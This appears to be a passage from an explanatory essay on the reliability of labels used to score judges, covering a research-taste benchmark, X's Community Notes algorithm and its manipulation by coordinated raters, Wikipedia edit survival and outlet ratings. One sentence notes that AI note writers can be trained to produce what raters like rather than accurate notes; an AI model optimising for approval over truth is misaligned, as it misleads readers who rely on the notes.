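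The filtered labels may be more reliable than the other researchers' scores. If the labels were perfect, a perfect judge would score 100% and the experts' true accuracy would be 77%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which case is closer to the truth. In either case, once a model approaches the accuracy of the labels, the benchmark can no longer measure whether the model is improving. A model could score higher than a perfect judge by learning the ten researchers' mistakes.

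Improving the labels was therefore worthwhile. Before discussion and without a confidence filter, researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question. On the same assumptions, a perfect judge would have matched just 62% of those labels, so the test could hardly have distinguished it from a mediocre one. Discussion and the confidence filter raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. But the filters also removed the close calls, so the test contains mainly comparisons that at least one expert found easy.

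Discussion can correct only some disagreements. Baig and colleagues classified the researchers' disagreements. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might eventually show who was right. In another 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality. Those cases may have no correct answer, so the label depends on whose priorities the benchmark adopted.

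The sample is also small. With 92 comparisons, the 95% margin of error around the best model's 60% is about ten points either way, and the comparisons overlap because they involve only 50 proposals. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

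At least one cause of the models' failures seems fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on comparisons between proposals for the same question, but there were only 18 such comparisons. A better test would be to carry out a random sample of the proposals and look at the results. That would take months, and experts would still have to decide which results were worth having.

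## Notes on posts, where the judges also produce the label

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and they rate one another's notes. These ratings, rather than an expert panel, decide which notes the public sees. X then scores the volunteers by how well they agreed with those decisions. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), which now covers data up to June 2026, reports that 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note. Meta's *Community Notes* also requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past, so the quality of this kind of label matters beyond X.

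### How a note gets a verdict

1. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note, usually with a link to a source. Newcomers must first earn this right by rating other people's notes.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. Once the note has at least five ratings, a statistical model estimates how helpful it is, apart from the raters' viewpoints.
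4. If the estimate is high enough, the note becomes "Helpful" and X shows it under the post. Otherwise it becomes "Not Helpful" or, far more often, stays at "Needs More Ratings".
5. X repeats the calculation as ratings arrive, so the status can change.

The model predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint and the note's viewpoint, both positions on a single axis. The model infers these positions from who has agreed with whom, without any labels for left or right. The product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, so the model predicts a good rating even if the note is poor. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic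 rule, which is to show a note if its helpfulness i_n is above 0.4 and its viewpoint f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and 100 equally lenient people rate two notes. Eighty raters are on the left (viewpoint −1) and 20 are on the right (viewpoint +1).

| | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | Total | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
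| Note A | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Note B | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Both notes have 80% support, but X shows only note A. For note B, the model must satisfy 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0 for right-wing raters. This gives a helpfulness i_n of 0.3, which another thousand left-wing supporters would not raise.

If nobody on the right has rated a note, only the left-hand equation remains, and many combinations of helpfulness and viewpoint satisfy it. The model chooses among them by penalising large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty is five times heavier for helpfulness (0.15 times its square) than for viewpoint (0.03 times its square). With unanimous support from the left, the model therefore attributes five sixths of that support to viewpoint and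 estimates a helpfulness of about 0.13, so even a good note stays hidden until people on the right have rated it.

### Scoring the raters and authors

X uses the final status of each note as the label for everyone who rated it. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in the version of September 2024, gives a rater's score as

(s − 10h) / t.

A rater's score is the share of their valid ratings that matched the note's final status, minus a penalty for each note they rated helpful that the system classed as harassment or abuse. Nine matches in twelve valid ratings give a score of 0.75, and rating one abusive note helpful would cut that to −0.08. X often revises such details, but *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same principle, that a contributor's "rating impact" rises when a rating agrees with the note's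 eventual status and falls when it doesn't.

Under the 2024 rules, a rating is valid only if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict. Otherwise, anyone could build a perfect record by copying the verdicts on old notes. The limit is 48 hours because X publishes all rating data after that time. If a note switches between Helpful and Not Helpful, X also accepts ratings made before the latest switch, since nobody could have known the new verdict. People who copied the old verdict are then marked wrong.

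The rule prevents copying, but a rater can still score well by predicting what others will find helpful, much as UMA's voters can by predicting one another's votes on Polymarket.

X calculates the notes' scores in two rounds, and the second round excludes raters with poor records. To count in the second round, a rater needed at least ten ratings, at least one valid rating and a score of at least 0.66. If the rater had also written notes, the share of those notes rated Helpful had to be at least five times the share rated Not Helpful, and their average helpfulness score had to be at least 0.05.

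After one valid rating, a rater's score is either 0 or 1, so someone who matches half of all verdicts has an even chance of passing. The beta formula would avoid this by pulling short records towards the average. The cut-off is also easier to pass than it looks, because most verdicts are Helpful. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 were Helpful, 3.5% were Not Helpful and 87.1% had no verdict. If valid ratings are spread evenly over the notes with verdicts, a rater who calls everything helpful matches 73% of verdicts (9.4/12.9) and passes, unless they fail for calling an abusive note helpful. The model would discount such a lenient rater's ratings, but the filter would treat them as reliable.

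### When the label depends on the scores

The ratings determine a note's status, the status determines the raters' scores, and the scores determine whose ratings count. This loop estimates reliability from agreement, so, as with other such methods, an error that raters share can be counted as correct.

Suppose a misleading post misuses a statistic, and 75 of 100 raters, from both sides of politics, share the misunderstanding and reject every note that explains it. Under a rule that Community Notes (2025) added to its documentation, a note becomes Not Helpful if few enough raters on each side like it, and 25% support on both sides is low enough. An informed rater with twelve valid ratings, five of them on such notes, scores 0.58 if she matches the verdict on the other seven. X then ignores her ratings on every subject. Once it has excluded the other informed raters too, support for the next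 correct explanation falls from 25% to zero. Separating out viewpoints doesn't help, because this error is unrelated to the left-right axis.

Some verdicts don't pass through this filter, because X also runs separate models for some topics, which keep all the ratings because there are too few to discard any. But Community Notes also uses an author's past success as one of the criteria for showing a new note to raters, according to its September 2024 documentation. An author with a good record therefore gets more ratings and more chances of a verdict, while an equally good note by a newcomer is more likely to wait.

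Truong and colleagues tested the whole process on simulated data, where they knew how helpful each note was. They generated ratings from the same equation that the algorithm assumes, matched the numbers of ratings per note and per rater to X's data, and ran X's published code on them. When each of 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

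The results were much worse with realistic numbers of ratings. Across 20,000 notes, which averaged 92 ratings each but in many cases had far fewer, the algorithm withheld a large share of the helpful notes. Truong and colleagues report this share as 30–40% for their baseline in one place, but as above 40% under all conditions in another. It exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. The algorithm rarely published more than 20% of the unhelpful notes, so it mostly erred by withholding helpful ones. When the notes were highly polarised, however, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

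The filter also failed when about 12% of raters voted down every note they recognised as helpful. These raters shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer identified them as unreliable, and the algorithm then published no helpful notes. A coordinated group that attacked only notes with one viewpoint could suppress all of those notes if it made up about 20% of raters, or as little as 5% when honest raters were polarised or preferred certain viewpoints. Notes with the other viewpoint were hardly affected.

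These figures show what can happen, but they are probably a poor estimate of X's actual error rates. The simulated attackers knew exactly which notes deserved publication, which real attackers can't know. About 20% of notes in the simulation were published when nobody cheated, roughly twice the share on X. Many of the errors were also close calls, since the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have been published. Most withheld notes on X get no verdict, so ratings of those notes are left out of the raters' records instead of being marked wrong. The attacks are more worrying for credibility estimates, because they can turn honest raters' correct ratings into recorded mistakes.

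### Verdicts that change after publication

Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes that contributors wrote between late 2022 and mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their Helpful status. Notes on health, on politics, and on posts by accounts with many followers were more likely to lose that status. If a note drops back to Needs More Ratings, a rater who correctly anticipated the first verdict loses the credit, because a note without a verdict produces no valid ratings.

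Displaying a note also changed who rated it. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before and after a note first appeared and estimated an immediate 39% increase in the number of ratings. The increase was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for those that stayed. They also compared each rater's voting history with that of the note's author. After display, helpful votes increasingly outnumbered unhelpful ones among like-minded raters, while opponents' votes shifted toward unhelpful. When they reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the estimated helpfulness of the notes that later disappeared rose more than that of the notes that stayed.

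They conclude that disappearance has less to do with quality than with partisan or strategic voting. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* provides some direct evidence of strategy. It found people on the messaging app Telegram trying to push displayed notes back out of sight. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because their measure, helpful votes minus unhelpful ones, can change when more people vote even if opinions stay the same. Suppose that before display like-minded raters split 8 helpful to 2 unhelpful and opponents split 1 to 3. Doubling the votes moves the balances from +6 and −2 to +12 and −4, which widens the gap between the groups even though neither has become more partisan.

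Some notes would disappear even without partisanship. X recalculates the scores repeatedly and displays a note as soon as one estimate is high enough. If a note's score would settle at 0.38 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, one estimate has a 34% chance of exceeding the 0.4 threshold, and at least one of three independent estimates has a 72% chance. Such a note is displayed by luck, and its removal when more ratings arrive corrects the mistake.

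X has since tried to make the first verdict more reliable. In March 2025 Community Notes introduced a delay of 30 minutes for every note that reaches the threshold, and up to three hours for notes that a separate model predicts will lose their status. During the delay, contributors can see a preview and add ratings. X accepted that the longer delay could affect up to 60% of notes that would have remained Helpful anyway, compared with 25% under the old settings. The 30.2% predates this change, so the current figure may be lower. But the delay also makes notes appear later, and one study that Mohammadi and colleagues review found that notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

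### Locking the status

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) report in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that X locks a note's status after two weeks without changes.

Locking protects old notes from later voting campaigns and gives raters a settled record. It also makes the labels of old and new notes more comparable, because they are fixed at the same age. Two weeks is long enough for most notes that ever get a verdict. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data up to March 2026, found that the median time to a first verdict was about six hours.

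Later evidence can't correct a locked label. Suppose a note denies that a company is planning layoffs, raters on both sides find it helpful, and the company announces the layoffs a month later. The note remains Helpful, and a rater who doubted it still has that rating counted against her. Locking also rewards a campaign that gets a note removed just before the deadline, since the note's defenders can't then reverse the result. X could keep the public status locked and still measure both problems with a random audit of old notes.

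### The notes that never get a verdict

Nearly nine in ten notes stay at Needs More Ratings, for two different reasons. R Street Institute explains that some have too few raters, while others have plenty of ratings but support from only one side. The algorithm blocks notes of the second kind but leaves them without a verdict, in case raters on the other side later support them. Treating both kinds as failures confuses neglected notes with controversial ones.

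Dropping the notes without a verdict is no better if the aim is to learn about notes in general. In *CommunityNotes*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 104,966 posts to train models that predict whether a note is helpful, and removed every note without a verdict. The best models had F1 scores above 0.9 on the rest. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.) But these were the notes on which raters had agreed, so the test gives no evidence about the remaining majority, which includes the divisive notes for which a prediction would be most useful.

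Missing verdicts also bias the raters' records. Someone who mainly rates notes about elections gets far fewer labels than someone who mainly rates notes about celebrities or online scams. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that requiring agreement across viewpoints makes the system least effective on polarising subjects. A good rater score is therefore mostly evidence of judgement on uncontroversial notes.

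### AI writers and scarce raters

Since 2025 X has let outside developers' AI systems write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argued for allowing this as long as people decide which notes to show. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* points out that the AI accounts can't rate notes, so every note they write adds to the work of human raters.

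So far, AI accounts have used raters' work efficiently. Between September 2025 and March 2026, R Street Institute counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts, or 7.4% of all notes. About 18.0% of these became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. X collected 304 ratings for each AI note it displayed and 908 for each human note it displayed. These figures imply that AI notes received about 5% of all ratings and made up 13.9% of the Helpful notes.

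The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because 17.6% of human notes did not call the post misleading, an option that AI writers lack. Leaving those notes out would raise the human rate to at most 10.8%, the figure if none of them became Helpful. AI writers may also choose easier posts. X publishes the ratings, so developers can train their systems to write what raters like, which does not necessarily make the notes more accurate.

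Rating capacity could become a serious limit. Contributors supplied about 5 million ratings a month during the study. AI accounts wrote 8,109 notes in February 2026 and people were writing around 60,000 a month, which works out to about 75 ratings per note. If AI output rose tenfold and the number of ratings stayed the same, the average would fall to about 36. Simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that sparse ratings make the algorithm withhold many more good notes.

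Few people rate X's newer "collaborative notes", which an AI model drafts and revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions written up to May 2026 and found that revisions generally improved the notes' helpfulness scores. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones over the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting all its versions together, while the median human note had 23. X treats each revision as a new note, so it starts without ratings, and only 41% of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues propose carrying some of the earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how opinion has changed.

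R Street Institute suggests sending raters to notes by authors whose notes usually succeed once they get a verdict. Among notes with verdicts, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. The proposal would probably increase the number of notes on display, but success among notes with verdicts is a weak guide to the notes still waiting for one. The proposal would also strengthen established authors' existing advantage. Sending some raters to notes at random would be less efficient in the short run, but it would show how good the neglected notes are.

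### Whether helpful notes are accurate

Contributors rate a note's helpfulness, which is different from its truth. Xing and colleagues found that the most common reasons for rejecting notes included that no note was needed and that the note missed key points. An accurate note can be rejected for either reason, so a Not Helpful status is a poor indicator that a note is false.

Independent checks suggest that notes are often accurate. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. But according to Mohammadi and colleagues, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election.

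A high accuracy rate among displayed notes doesn't show that the hidden ones are bad. Suppose contributors write 1,000 notes, 700 of them accurate, and X displays 100, of which 97 are accurate. The other 900 include 603 accurate notes, or 67%. A note's chance of being accurate therefore rises from 70% to 97% if X displays it, but falls only to 67% if X doesn't. An author should get much more credit for a displayed note than blame for a hidden one.

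Professional fact-checkers also tend to agree with contributors, but their conclusions are not fully independent. One note in twenty cites a fact-checking source, so some of the agreement comes from contributors repeating what the professionals had published. In a cleaner test, experts would check a random sample of notes of every status, including those without a verdict, and would not see the status or the ratings.

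### Edits that survive on Wikipedia

Wikipedia edits can be labelled without ratings, by whether later editors keep or undo them. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) uses this label to score authors, who gain reputation when later editors preserve their contributions and lose it when someone soon undoes them.

In simplified form, let d be the number of words that differ between two versions of a page. The quality of an edit is

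[d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after),

where "before" and "after" are the versions on either side of the edit, and "later" is a version by somebody else. If an author changes ten words and a later editor restores two of them, the result is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. An edit that survives intact gets 1, and one that somebody completely reverses gets −1.

Adler and de Alfaro applied their reputation system to the entire Italian and French Wikipedias. Changes by low-reputation authors were more likely than average to be undone later, and human judges were more likely to rate them poor. The human judgements are stronger evidence than the reversals, because the system uses reversals to calculate reputation.

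Survival provides a label for far more contributions than the verdicts on X do, but an edit can also survive because nobody checked it. An error that one reader in 1,000 would notice and correct has a 74% chance of surviving for a month on a page with ten readers a day, and almost no chance on a page with 1,000 readers a day. Comparing an edit with later versions, as Adler and de Alfaro did, is better than counting days, but an editor who fixes a comma may not have checked the rest of the page. Authors can also protect their reputations by avoiding disputed subjects, where even good edits get reversed. And the system gives more weight to later editors with high reputations, so it has a loop much like the one on X.

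### Judging an article by its source

Another shortcut is to rate whole news outlets and give every article its outlet's rating. Chuai and colleagues similarly assessed the quality of notes using ratings of the websites the notes cited. This shortcut takes almost no effort and gives a label immediately, but a note can misrepresent an excellent source, and an unreliable outlet can publish a true story.

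The method can be badly misleading for rating judges. Suppose 95 of 100 articles from a trusted outlet are accurate, and 60 of 100 from a distrusted one. Labelling every article by its outlet mislabels 65 of the 200. Tara reads each article and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the article is accurate, while Umar looks only at the outlet's name.

| | Actually right | Matches the outlet's rating |
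|---|---|---|
| Tara | 90% | 64% |
| Umar | 67.5% | 100% |

Umar gains credit for using the same shortcut as the people who made the label, and Tara loses credit for noticing exceptions. The surrogate correction would not help, because the label's errors favour Umar.

Outlet ratings are more defensible for comparing large groups of articles, such as the news posted in two communities. Even then, they work only if people share typical articles from each outlet. A community that shares mostly the accurate stories from a distrusted outlet would look less well informed than it is.
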